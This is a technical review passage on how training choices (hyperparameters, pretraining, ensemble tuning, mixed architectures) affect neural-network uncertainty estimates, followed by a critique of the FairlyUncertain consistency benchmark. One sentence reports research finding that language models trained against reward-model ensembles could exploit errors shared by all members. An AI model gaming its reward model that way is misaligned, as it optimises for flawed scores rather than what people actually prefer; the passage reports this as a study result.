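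Two features of the design could distort that share, in opposite directions. The average of ten networks still has a tenth of the seed variance, which the calculation counts in the data part. For small disagreements, mutual information on a yes/no question is about $\text{variance}/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$, so the ratios in the first column should be about 0.1 too high, except for the ImageNet ratio, which should be about 0.25 too high, or half its reported value. However, reweighting may change networks less than a new sample would. In the infinite-width limit with squared error, a network that fits every example exactly learns the same function whatever positive weights the examples have, so this bootstrap would find no data part. Miller and Blume, who drew new samples, found that the sample and the seed mattered about equally.

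Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. A larger ensemble makes the average prediction depend less on the seeds. The reported spread becomes less noisy but doesn't shrink, because it estimates how much single networks differ. If the members' predictions are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation among five of them has a relative error of about 35%, so two five-member ensembles from the same pipeline will typically give the same student spreads that differ by about 40%.

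### Hyperparameters

The largest search over settings is by Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*. They compared five kinds of network that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. For each kind, they varied the activation function, the width and number of layers, and the strength of regularisation, trying 500 settings for each of six elements and 250 for a seventh, carbon, for a total of 16,250 networks. They conclude that performance is highly sensitive to the settings and that using one fixed set of hyperparameters is likely to put some of the methods at a disadvantage. The same concern applies to any comparison that uses a single recipe, such as Sharma and colleagues' test of eleven backbones.

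The search selected networks by validation loss, and the researchers then measured calibration by the gap between each predicted standard deviation and the absolute error. This measure slightly favours overconfidence. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, a model scores best by predicting about 8, the average absolute error. Where similar training structures were rare, learned variances tended to overstate the errors and ensembles tended to understate them.

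Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, fitted variational Bayesian networks to two simple synthetic functions, one with a single input and one with two, using 750 combinations of seven hyperparameters for each. They evaluated the uncertainty estimates with the interval score, which adds the width of the prediction intervals to a penalty for outcomes outside them. They then used a statistical model of the results to estimate how much of the variation in the score each hyperparameter explains, both alone and with its interactions with the others included. Each cell in the table gives the result for the one-input function first.

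| Hyperparameter | Share alone | Share with interactions | What worked better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.76 | An intermediate value |
| Training steps | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.41 | More |
| Standard deviation of the prior | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.40 | Near 1 / small |
| Hidden units | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 0.44 | Fewer |
| Weight on the prior | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.18 | Lower |
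| Weight samples per step | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.23 | More |
| Mean of the prior | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.25 / 0.37 | Unclear |

The shares in the second column add up to 0.39 and 0.28. Interactions account for the rest, so changing one hyperparameter at a time would miss most of the variation. Koermer and Klein repeated the experiment with the Rényi divergence, a different measure of how far the fitted distribution is from the true posterior. Interactions then accounted for about 80% of the variation, and fewer weight samples worked better.

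The weight on the prior directly affects epistemic uncertainty. Multiplying the prior term of the loss by 0.1 is equivalent to counting every observation ten times. For a simple average estimated from plenty of data, that would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ without any new data. The interval score may barely reflect such a change, because the intervals also include the noise, whose variance Koermer and Klein supplied to the networks. The lower weight may therefore have scored best because it improved the fit, not the uncertainty estimates.

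### Pretraining

Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ten-member ensembles with variance heads to predict the energies of molecules. Accurate energies take a lot of computation, so they had 5,000 for training, along with 50,000 approximations that take less. They trained some ensembles only on the accurate energies, and others on the approximations first and then on the accurate energies. They repeated the experiment on five splits of the data.

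Pretraining raised the epistemic share of the total uncertainty. On ordinary low-energy configurations, the median ratio of disagreement to average predicted variance rose from 0.39 to 0.59, which raised the epistemic share from 28% to 37%. Midway through the range of higher energies, which neither group of models had seen in training, the ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

It also made the estimates better at ranking errors. These are the rank correlations between each estimate and the squared error, without and with pretraining:

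| Test configurations | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar molecules | 0.365 → 0.463 | 0.338 → 0.492 | 0.377 → 0.500 |
| New molecules | 0.402 → 0.490 | 0.370 → 0.501 | 0.411 → 0.518 |
| Low energies, as in training | 0.310 → 0.420 | 0.255 → 0.449 | 0.315 → 0.457 |
| Higher energies than in training | 0.533 → 0.626 | 0.445 → 0.589 | 0.556 → 0.640 |

Without pretraining, ensemble disagreement predicted the errors least well on every test set, but with pretraining it predicted them better than the learned variance did, except at the higher energies. Pretraining would therefore change which of the two estimates a developer chose based on this test.

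Better ranking didn't always bring better calibration. Tolloso and colleagues grouped the test configurations by predicted variance and measured the relative gap between predicted variance and squared error in each group. Pretraining reduced this gap slightly on new molecules, from 0.39 to 0.32, but raised it from 1.64 to 2.97 at the higher energies. Recalibrating on familiar configurations raised the higher-energy gap further, to 8.11, because the errors there were larger than any used to fit the correction.

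The learned variance caused most of the underestimation. If every variance head matched its own member's squared error, the total variance would exceed the squared error of the ensemble's mean by twice the disagreement. So when the total is too small, the learned variances must be too small. They follow the training residuals, which kept shrinking during fine-tuning while the errors on new configurations did not. Based on validation loss, the best stopping point came after only one to three passes through the accurate energies, compared with 30 to 111 without pretraining. In runs that continued to 100 passes, the predicted variances on unfamiliar configurations were between 10 and 100 times too small. The label "aleatoric" also fits poorly here, because a given method of computing energies always returns the same answer for the same configuration, so the outcomes contain no noise.

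Pretraining also cut the typical prediction error at low energies from 15.6 to 7.9 meV per atom. But the pretrained networks had far more training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining itself from that of the extra data.

Each member in this experiment had its own pretraining run. Developers often save money by fine-tuning all members from one pretrained network, which removes a source of disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) showed this for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Members that shared a pretraining seed disagreed less than members with different seeds. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also generalised better, but language models trained against them could still exploit mistakes that all the members made.

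Those experiments used models that are small by current standards, but the limitation is general. Tolloso and colleagues note that ensemble spread can't reveal an error that every member shares. Jain and Bates's results on skin lesions and news also come from members built on the same pretrained network, so their seed component doesn't include variation from the pretraining seed.

### Tuning the ensemble instead of its members

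Developers usually tune one network and reuse its settings for every member. The best settings for an ensemble can be different, because for squared error

$$\text{error of the ensemble}=\text{average error of the members}-\text{variance among the members}.$$

If two members predict 68 and 72 for a student who scores 69, their squared errors are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. The ensemble's prediction of 70 has a squared error of 1, which is that average minus the variance of 4 between the members. A setting that makes the members slightly worse but more varied can therefore improve the ensemble, and a developer who looks at one network at a time won't notice.

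Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared two ways of choosing weight decay for ensembles of four or eight members on four classification tasks. The first uses the value with the best validation NLL for a single network, and the second uses the value with the best validation NLL for the whole ensemble. Each table cell gives the ensemble's test result with the first value and then with the second. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

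| Network and data | Weight decay | Errors | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.00075 → 0.00056 | 4.09% → 4.12% | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.009 → 0.006 |
| Graph network, NCI1 | 0.0032 → 0.0027 | 19.2% → 18.5% | 0.443 → 0.435 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| Fully connected, forest cover types | 0.000056 → 0.000018 | 3.31% → 3.16% | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
| Recurrent network, AG News | 0.000056 for both | 7.55% | 0.232 | 0.020 |

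The ensemble worked best with less regularisation on three of the four tasks. The gains were small, and calibration got worse on forest cover types. Joint tuning also requires training a whole ensemble for each regularisation value.

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the predictions less confident. Tuning one constant jointly for the whole ensemble takes very little compute, but it barely helped. Without scaling, the ensemble's NLL was 0.134 on CIFAR-10 and 0.235 on AG News. With 5% of the data held out for tuning, joint scaling gave 0.133 and 0.234, while fitting a separate constant for each member made the results worse, at 0.136 and 0.242. Averaging already makes predictions less confident, so members that are individually calibrated can form an underconfident ensemble. Joint scaling also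 needs enough held-out data. With only 100 CIFAR-10 images, its average NLL was 1.05, with a standard error of 0.91.

Early stopping gave the clearest benefit. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped all members once the ensemble ceased to improve, instead of stopping each member on its own, training lasted longer and the ensemble made fewer errors and had a lower NLL. The effect on average mutual information varied by task. The longer training reduced it in the fully connected networks, raised it in the recurrent ones and left it about the same in the other two. A change that improves accuracy on every task can therefore raise or lower the uncertainty estimates.

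Their most striking result on spread comes from a side experiment with BatchEnsemble, a method that needs less compute because the members share most of their weights and each rescales them with a few numbers of its own. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared ways to initialise those numbers on CIFAR-10, giving the members partly overlapping validation sets. Values close to 1 gave an error rate of 8.2% and a mutual information of 0.012, while random values of +1 or −1 gave 8.1% and 0.106. The initialisation therefore changed the spread about ninefold with almost no effect on accuracy. The NLL was 0.456 with values close to 1 and 0.259 with random signs, so a developer who looked beyond accuracy would have noticed the difference. The ensemble initialised close to 1 also trained for longer, probably because information about one member's validation images leaked through the shared weights and delayed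 the stopping point.

### Members with different settings

The networks in an ensemble can also differ in choices that developers usually fix, such as hyperparameters and architecture. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) built hyper-deep ensembles, which combine networks with different hyperparameters and different seeds, picked from a random search. Zaidi and colleagues (2021) searched in a similar way for sets of different architectures. Both groups reported better results than from varying the seed alone.

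Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol (2023), in *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions*, gave each of the five small regression networks in an anchored ensemble a different activation function. In an anchored ensemble, a penalty pulls each member towards its own random starting weights. Across 25 datasets, most of them synthetic, mixing the activation functions lowered the NLL on 23. On a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data, the NLL fell from 38.8 to 2.2 while the prediction error rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.8, so the improvement came from wider error bars.

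Wider error bars scored better in these tests because many test inputs lay outside the training range, where most methods were far too confident. Even the mixed ensemble had an NLL of 41 on Boston house prices, which corresponds to typical errors of roughly nine predicted standard deviations. One of the seven available activation functions was the identity, which turns a network into a linear regression. Such a network's predictions will differ from those of the other members wherever the true relationship is curved, even where there is plenty of data. Stoyanova and colleagues chose the functions for variety rather than suitability to the task, so part of the spread may come from members that are wrong. Hyper-deep ensembles did badly in the same tests, with an NLL above 100 on 11 datasets, compared with 8 for standard deep ensembles.

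For ensembles of large classifiers, the evidence is against increasing diversity for its own sake. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised disagreement between members. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks, such as 8-layer ResNets, but harmed ensembles of 18-layer ResNets. Penalising it in ensembles of large networks was usually harmless and sometimes helped.

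They trace this to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose two members both give the right class a probability of 0.99, so each has a loss of 0.01. If one drops to 0.69 to make the members differ, their average loss rises to 0.19. Averaging their predictions reduces this by only 0.016, so the ensemble's loss is 0.17, compared with 0.01 before the change.

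Different architectures can add variety without weakening the members. Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks and found that mixed architectures did slightly better than identical ones. Using stronger networks helped far more, even though stronger networks disagreed less. Wimer and colleagues similarly found that, on average, the single best network from a search predicted better than an ensemble of the search's ten best settings. Averaging beats the best member only if the benefit from disagreement exceeds the best member's lead over the average member, and that lead can be large after a search through hundreds of settings.

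These results are consistent with each other if variety mainly helps small or overconfident models. However, they concern the quality of the ensemble's predictions. Even without improving accuracy, an ensemble can give uncertainty estimates that depend less on one developer's choices.

### Does variety make the estimates more consistent?

None of these studies of tuning and mixing built two ensembles separately and compared their uncertainty estimates for the same inputs. They report accuracy, NLL, calibration or average spread, and Tolloso and colleagues correlate uncertainty with error. The closest test of consistency is Jain and Bates's comparison of an ordinary ensemble with the seed part, which found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 across individual test inputs. But both sides used the same architecture and hyperparameters, and one side was an average over several ensembles, which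 removes much of the noise that two single ensembles would show.

Mixing settings within an ensemble can bring different developers' estimates closer together. Suppose that networks with strong weight decay have a spread of 2 points for Ana, networks with weak weight decay have a spread of 6, and both kinds predict 70 on average. Two developers who each pick one setting could report estimates that differ by a factor of three. If both use large ensembles with equal numbers of each kind, both will report $\sqrt{(2^2+6^2)/2}\approx4.5$. This agreement depends on their mixing the same settings in the same proportions. A developer who uses three strongly regularised networks for every weakly regularised one will report about 3.5, and nothing in the procedure shows which mixture is right for Ana.

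## How does the FairlyUncertain benchmark test consistency, and what did it find?

Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark, *FairlyUncertain*, makes the comparison that the studies of tuning and mixing left out. It trains the same kind of model with several hyperparameter settings and records how much each person's uncertainty estimate changes. The benchmark comes from research on algorithmic fairness, so its datasets describe people and its models make the kind of predictions that affect them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Rosenblatt announced the preprint in October 2024. A Python package of the same name lets other researchers add their own datasets, models and metrics.

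### The two axioms

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) introduced the term "learning pipeline" in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, and their definition also includes the choice of architecture and training set.

Rosenblatt and Witter call two pipelines similar if they differ in one hyperparameter, by no more than some threshold $\tau$. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the two values of that hyperparameter, and $\sigma_h(x)$ the uncertainty estimate for person $x$ at value $h$. The consistency axiom then amounts to

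$$|h-h'|\le\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sigma_h(x)\approx\sigma_{h'}(x)\ \text{ for every } x.$$

With a threshold of 1, for example, decision trees of depth 5 and depth 6 should give Ana about the same estimate. The axiom doesn't specify how close the estimates must be, so the benchmark can rank methods but has no passing score.

A model that always outputs an uncertainty of 0 satisfies this axiom perfectly, so there is a second axiom, calibration, which requires the estimates to match the randomness in the observed outcomes. Rosenblatt and Witter check it with the NLL on test data, which is infinite if a model gives an uncertainty of 0 for even one wrong prediction. They also group people with similar estimates and compare each group's average estimate with the actual scatter of its outcomes.

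A constant estimate above zero is harder to rule out. A model that assigns everyone the average noise is perfectly consistent, and it also passes the group check because everyone falls into one group, where the average is correct. Only the NLL can show that such a model is worse than one that distinguishes between people with different noise levels. The benchmark's regression results don't include a constant-variance baseline, so they don't show how much the other methods gain by varying the estimate from person to person.

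### Sweeping depth in boosted trees

All the models in the consistency tests use XGBoost, software that builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Five of the ten datasets have yes/no outcomes and five have numerical outcomes. They range from 747 people in IHDP (infants' cognitive test scores) to 68,995 in Twins (numbers of prenatal visits).

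Rosenblatt and Witter vary two hyperparameters, one at a time, over ranges in which accuracy stays similar. The maximum depth limits how many yes/no questions a tree can ask in a row. At a depth of 6, the default according to the documentation of XGBoost, one tree can sort people into at most 64 groups. The other hyperparameter, $\gamma$, is the smallest reduction in loss that justifies a further split, and its default is 0. XGBoost splits a group into a left and a right part only if

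$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right]-\gamma$$

is positive. $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the people in each part, and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant. Suppose the current prediction is 5 points too high for two students and 5 points too low for two others. With half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda=1$, separating the two pairs gives $\frac{1}{2}(100/3+100/3)-\gamma\approx33.3-\gamma$. The tree makes the split at $\gamma=30$ but not at $\gamma=40$.

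For each person, the researchers compute the standard deviation of the estimates across depths. A method's consistency score is the largest of these standard deviations, so lower is better. If Ana's estimates at three depths are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and Ben's are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, their standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.16. If Ben's is the largest, the method's score is 0.16, even if everyone else's estimates are stable.

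### Four estimates for yes/no outcomes

Two of the four methods for yes/no outcomes calculate uncertainty from predicted values. The bagged ensemble trains its members on random resamples of the training data and uses the standard deviation of their predictions. Binomial NLL trains a classifier with the usual classification loss and converts its predicted probability $p$ into the standard deviation of the outcome, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

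In the selective ensemble of Black and colleagues, each member votes for a class. A two-sided binomial test then checks whether the two leading classes could be equally popular among all the models the pipeline might have produced. The ensemble returns the winning class if the p-value is at most a chosen $\alpha$ and abstains otherwise. With ten members and $\alpha=0.05$, it makes a prediction on a 9–1 vote (p-value 0.02) and abstains on an 8–2 vote (p-value 0.11).

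Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, also count votes. They define self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same learning process, trained on different samples, give a person the same label. If $B_0$ of $B$ models vote "no" and $B_1$ vote "yes", the estimate is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

The ensemble typically has 101 models, so self-consistency is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.495 for a 51–50 vote. The ensemble abstains when self-consistency falls below a chosen level. The examples use 0.75, which means one class needs at least 87 votes. With random forests on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, where the label is effectively a coin flip.

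Rosenblatt and Witter turn both vote counts into uncertainty estimates that rise as the vote gets closer. The four methods then measure quite different things, as three invented people with 100 models each show:

| Probability of "yes" from the models | Outcome standard deviation | Ensemble spread | Self-consistency | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 from all 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | Almost 0 |
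| 0.4 from 50 and 0.6 from 50 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 0.1 from 50 and 0.9 from 50 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.495 | 1 |

The outcome for the person in the top row is almost as uncertain as it can be, yet the vote is unanimous. The votes for the other two people are identical, although the models' confidence is far higher for the person in the bottom row.

### Results for yes/no outcomes

Each cell gives the results in the order bagged ensemble / selective ensemble / self-consistency ensemble / binomial NLL. Lower is better for both measures.

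| Dataset | People | Consistency score across depths | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.06 / 0.40 / 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 1.0 / 0.82 / 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | 0.06 / 0.44 / 0.25 / 0.07 | 1.8 / 1.8 / 1.5 / 0.6 |
| ACS (US census survey) | 16,249 | 0.08 / 0.45 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 1.1 / 1.1 / 1.0 / 0.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 30,488 | 0.09 / 0.45 / 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.42 / 0.2 |
| Adult (incomes) | 45,222 | 0.08 / 0.45 / 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.9 / 0.88 / 0.82 / 0.31 |

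The bagged ensemble was the most consistent across depths on every dataset, with binomial NLL close behind. All four methods gave stable estimates for some people, but the two voting methods varied drastically for others. Small changes in the members' probabilities can easily cause this, because a member's vote flips when its probability moves from 0.49 to 0.51. If three of ten members flip and a 9–1 vote becomes 6–4, the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.75.

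The ranking depended on which hyperparameter the researchers varied. When they changed $\gamma$ instead of depth, binomial NLL was clearly the most consistent.

Binomial NLL also had by far the best calibration. When Rosenblatt and Witter sorted people into five groups by their estimates, binomial NLL's uncertainty estimates came closest to the actual scatter of outcomes. The bagged ensemble's estimates also rose with the scatter, but those from the two voting methods had no visible relation to it.

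The NLL figures for the three ensembles need some interpretation. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has an NLL of 0.69, and on four of the five datasets all three ensembles did worse than that. The reason lies in how the benchmark scores them. It treats every estimate $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the outcome and solves for the probability,

$$p=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4\sigma^2}}{2},$$

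taking whichever solution is closer to the predicted label. A small ensemble spread therefore becomes near-certainty about the outcome.

On COMPAS, an ordinary classifier was wrong for 31.6% of people. If its spread were 0.06 for everyone, the conversion would give 99.6% confidence in every prediction and an NLL of 1.78, about the same as the bagged ensemble's 1.8. A standard deviation of 0.465, which matches the 31.6% error rate, would give an NLL of 0.62, close to the 0.6 from binomial NLL. The comparison therefore shows that ensemble spread is a poor substitute for outcome noise, but it doesn't test how well the spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

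### Results for numerical outcomes

For numerical outcomes, Rosenblatt and Witter compare the bagged ensemble with models trained on the ordinary Gaussian loss ("normal NLL"), β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$, and the faithful loss. They print the Gaussian loss as

$$-\log\sigma+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

which has the wrong sign on $\log\sigma$ and $x$ where the outcome $y$ should be. With a minus sign, both terms shrink as $\sigma$ grows, so training would push every stated uncertainty towards infinity. The results show nothing of the kind, so this is presumably a misprint and not an error in the code.

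The cells below follow the order bagged ensemble / normal NLL / β-NLL / faithful.

| Dataset | People | Consistency score across depths | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 747 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.08 | 3.9 / −0.60 / −0.60 / −0.58 |
| Insurance | 1,338 | 0.03 / 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 21 / −0.67 / −0.65 / −0.64 |
| Communities | 1,994 | 0.05 / 0.12 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 120 / 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Law School | 22,342 | 0.05 / 0.11 / 0.08 / 0.09 | 200 / −0.25 / −0.25 / −0.25 |
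| Twins | 68,995 | 0.09 / 0.20 / 3.26 / 0.19 | 160 / 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 |

The ensemble again had the best consistency scores, but its calibration was very poor. Its NLL of 120 on Communities, a dataset of violent crime rates, means that its root-mean-square error was about 15 estimated standard deviations. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate includes only the disagreement among its members and omits the noise term.

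Rosenblatt and Witter describe the three learned variances as comparably consistent to the ensemble, but Normal NLL's scores are between 2.2 and 4 times as high as the ensemble's. The comparison favors the ensemble, however, because its estimates are much too small, and multiplying every estimate by a constant multiplies the consistency score by the same constant. To match the errors on Communities, the ensemble's estimates would have to be about 15 times as large, which would raise its consistency score from 0.05 to nearly 0.8. Normal NLL scored 0.12 without rescaling. The factor of 15 may be too high for a typical community, since a few estimates near zero can dominate the NLL. Even so, much of the ensemble's apparent consistency could come from the small size of its estimates, just as always answering 0 would give a perfect consistency score.

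The oddest result is β-NLL's consistency score on Twins, reported as 3.26 ± 7.66. A consistency score can't be negative, so variation more than twice as large as the average means that a few runs had very high scores while most were low. The problem didn't show up in the NLL, which was 0.41 on Twins for β-NLL and the other two losses. The consistency score uses a maximum, so one person with unstable estimates is enough to make it high, but that person hardly affects the NLL because it is averaged over thousands of people.

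Apart from that outlier, the three losses score almost the same here. The boosted trees show no sign of the variance collapse that made the same losses perform differently in Jordahn and colleagues' neural networks, so the similar scores are weak evidence about how the losses would compare in a flexible network.

### Which scores are comparable?

The four methods for yes/no outcomes produce numbers on different scales. If a quantity has a range of width $R$, its standard deviation can't exceed $R/2$, and it reaches that limit when half the values are at each end. A p-value lies between 0 and 1, so the selective ensemble's score can reach 0.5. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome lies between 0 and 0.5, so binomial NLL's score can't exceed 0.25, and neither can the bagged ensemble's. With 101 models, self-consistency lies between 0.495 and 1, so its limit is also about 0.25.

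Rosenblatt and Witter don't make this adjustment, but the arithmetic is simple. On ACS:

| Method | Consistency score | Highest possible score | Share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged ensemble | 0.08 | 0.25 | 32% |
| Binomial NLL | 0.10 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Selective ensemble | 0.45 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Self-consistency ensemble | 0.26 | About 0.25 | About 100% |

(The 0.26 can slightly exceed the limit because of rounding, or because the usual sample standard deviation formula divides by one less than the number of settings.) The voting methods still score as much less consistent, but the selective ensemble's score is now 2.25 times that of binomial NLL instead of 4.5 times. The self-consistency ensemble, which looked better than the selective ensemble, now looks slightly worse. For at least one person, the self-consistency ensemble's estimate was near one end of its range at about half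 of the depths and near the other end at the rest.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either, because the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size. By default, the package trains on 80% of a dataset, which would leave about 150 people for testing in IHDP and 13,800 in Twins. If the individual standard deviations followed an exponential distribution, the largest would on average be 5.6 times the mean among 150 people and 10.1 times among 13,800. In the regression results, the ensemble's score rises from 0.02 on the smallest dataset to 0.09 on the largest, and never falls as the datasets get larger. Part of that increase may be due only to the number of people.

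A maximum also can't show whether a method is unstable for one person or for thousands, but Rosenblatt and Witter plot the range of estimates for every individual in an appendix. Other summary statistics would be easy to compute from the same runs.

### From trees to networks

Rosenblatt and Witter introduce the problem with neural network choices such as depth and activation function, but their sweeps cover only boosted trees. Depth in a tree limits how many conditions can combine to define a group of people, while depth in a wide network changes how strongly a correction at one input affects the prediction at another. The benchmark's scores therefore can't confirm or contradict the effects of network depth that Antorán and colleagues or Vieira and colleagues found. Rosenblatt and Witter suggest testing other models and hyperparameters.

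The definition of similar pipelines would also need to change. Depths of 5 and 6 differ by 1, but the difference between ReLU and tanh has no obvious numerical value, so a numerical threshold can't determine whether a change of activation function is small. Even for numerical hyperparameters, the threshold depends on the units. In the student example, whether a $\gamma$ of 30 prevents a split depends on the scale of the scores, and dividing the scores by 100 would make all the gains 10,000 times smaller. The same range of $\gamma$ can therefore be a gentle test for one loss or dataset and a severe one for another.

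Changing one hyperparameter at a time also misses interactions, which mattered a lot in Koermer and Klein's experiments. A method might be stable across depths at the default $\gamma$ but unstable at another value, and separate sweeps of depth and $\gamma$ would not reveal this.

The ensembles train on random resamples of the data, which may also add to their scores. If each depth uses new resamples, the estimates would vary somewhat even if depth had no effect. A single boosted model trained on all the data does not have this variation. Retraining each ensemble on new resamples at one fixed depth would show how much of its score comes from resampling.

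### Noisy outcomes and arbitrary decisions

Neither the method of Black and colleagues nor that of Cooper and colleagues was meant to estimate outcome noise, which is a good defense of their poor results. Cooper and colleagues state that self-consistency doesn't depend on the observed outcome, that it differs from calibration, and that a learning process can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. Self-consistency measures how arbitrary a decision is, meaning how easily the same process could have produced the opposite label.

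The selective ensemble uses its p-value only to decide whether to abstain. The p-value would make little sense as an estimate of noise, because it depends on how many models the developer trains. A 60% majority has a p-value of 0.75 with ten models and 0.06 with a hundred, although the person's outcome is equally uncertain in both cases.

Black and colleagues prove a limit on conflicting decisions. For any input, the probability that the ensemble returns a class other than the pipeline's most common one is at most $\alpha$. If the expected abstention rate is at most $\beta$, two such ensembles give different answers on at most a fraction $2(\alpha+\beta)$ of inputs, on average. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.03$, that is 16%. In their experiments on seven datasets, ensembles of ten models never contradicted each other when they made a prediction, and in most cases they abstained on 1% to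 5% of inputs. The guarantees cover random variation within one pipeline, such as different seeds, but not a change of depth.

Vote counts can also reveal a problem that binomial NLL can't. If one person's predicted probability is 0.4 at half of the depths and 0.6 at the others, the label flips, but the outcome standard deviation is 0.49 at every depth, so binomial NLL's uncertainty estimate for this person is perfectly consistent. Someone whose probability alternates between 0.001 and 0.06 gets the same "no" at every depth, yet the standard deviation alternates between 0.03 and 0.24, which gives a consistency score of 0.10. Binomial NLL's consistency score is most sensitive to changes in predicted probabilities near 0 or 1, where the label is least in doubt.

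Rosenblatt and Witter object that the voting methods pick up artefacts of the learning pipeline instead of inherent uncertainty. But Cooper and colleagues study those artefacts deliberately. Deeper trees can be more sensitive to changes in the training sample, so when self-consistency falls with depth, the measurement may be accurate.

The benchmark still shows a practical weakness in both methods. If a person's score moves from one end of its range to the other as depth changes, the developer's choice of depth determines whether the system decides that person's case or passes it to someone else. Abstaining avoids assigning an arbitrary label, but the selection of cases for abstention can still be arbitrary.

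### Does abstaining make decisions fairer?

Rosenblatt and Witter also let models abstain on the people with the highest uncertainty. On the ACS Income prediction task, models using binomial NLL made predictions for 83% of people, and the error rate fell from 22% to 18%. Abstaining at random left it at 22%. But the difference between demographic groups in the rate of positive predictions, known as statistical parity, hardly changed (0.18 without abstention and 0.19 with it). A method designed to equalise those rates reduced the difference to 0.03 without abstaining.

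FairlyUncertain presents this as the opposite of a main claim by Cooper and colleagues, who found that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once arbitrariness is accounted for. The two findings conflict less than it seems, because Cooper and colleagues compare error rates between groups, while statistical parity compares the predictions themselves. Even a perfect classifier will show a gap in statistical parity if the groups' actual outcomes differ, and there is little reason to expect abstention to close it.

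The results conflict more on error rates. On ACS Income, abstaining by self-consistency reduced the gap in error rates only from 0.165 to 0.155. However, the comparison on COMPAS uses different groups, since Cooper and colleagues divide the defendants by race and Rosenblatt and Witter list gender as the protected attribute. Abstention also wasn't the main reason Cooper and colleagues found small gaps on COMPAS. With logistic regression, the gap in false positive rates averaged 2.1 percentage points before any abstention, 3.0 points with their simple ensemble, and 1.8 points with a version that averages more before it abstains.

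For numerical outcomes, Rosenblatt and Witter propose a fairness measure built from the uncertainty estimates. It treats each prediction as a normal distribution with the estimated standard deviation and takes the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions. On the Law School dataset of students' grades, the gap was 0.97 for an ordinary regression model and 0.20 for normal NLL. They consider this a substantial improvement in fairness without any explicit intervention.

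Much of that improvement could come from the smoothing alone. If a model predicts 0 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other, the gap is 1 with a standard deviation of 0, 0.38 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.20 with a standard deviation of 2. The actual grades on Law School had a gap of 0.48, and correct distributions for each student would reproduce it, so 0.20 understates the real difference between the groups. By this measure, a pipeline with larger uncertainty estimates can look fairer than another with the same predictions.

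## How should one design a sensitivity test of one's own?

In a sensitivity test, a developer trains many versions of a pipeline on the same data and measures how much the uncertainty estimate for each observation changes. FairlyUncertain did this for boosted trees, varying one hyperparameter at a time. To judge how far to trust a particular network's estimates, a developer has to vary several settings together, and also needs to know how much the estimates would change if only the seed were different.

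### Data and settings

The training, validation and test sets should stay the same for every version, so that a changed estimate can only come from the pipeline. The test set doesn't need known outcomes, because we can see that two pipelines disagree about Ana without knowing her exam score, so it can include out-of-distribution inputs and recent cases from wherever the model will be used. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) compare methods by their agreement, partly because reliable labels are often missing in genomics.

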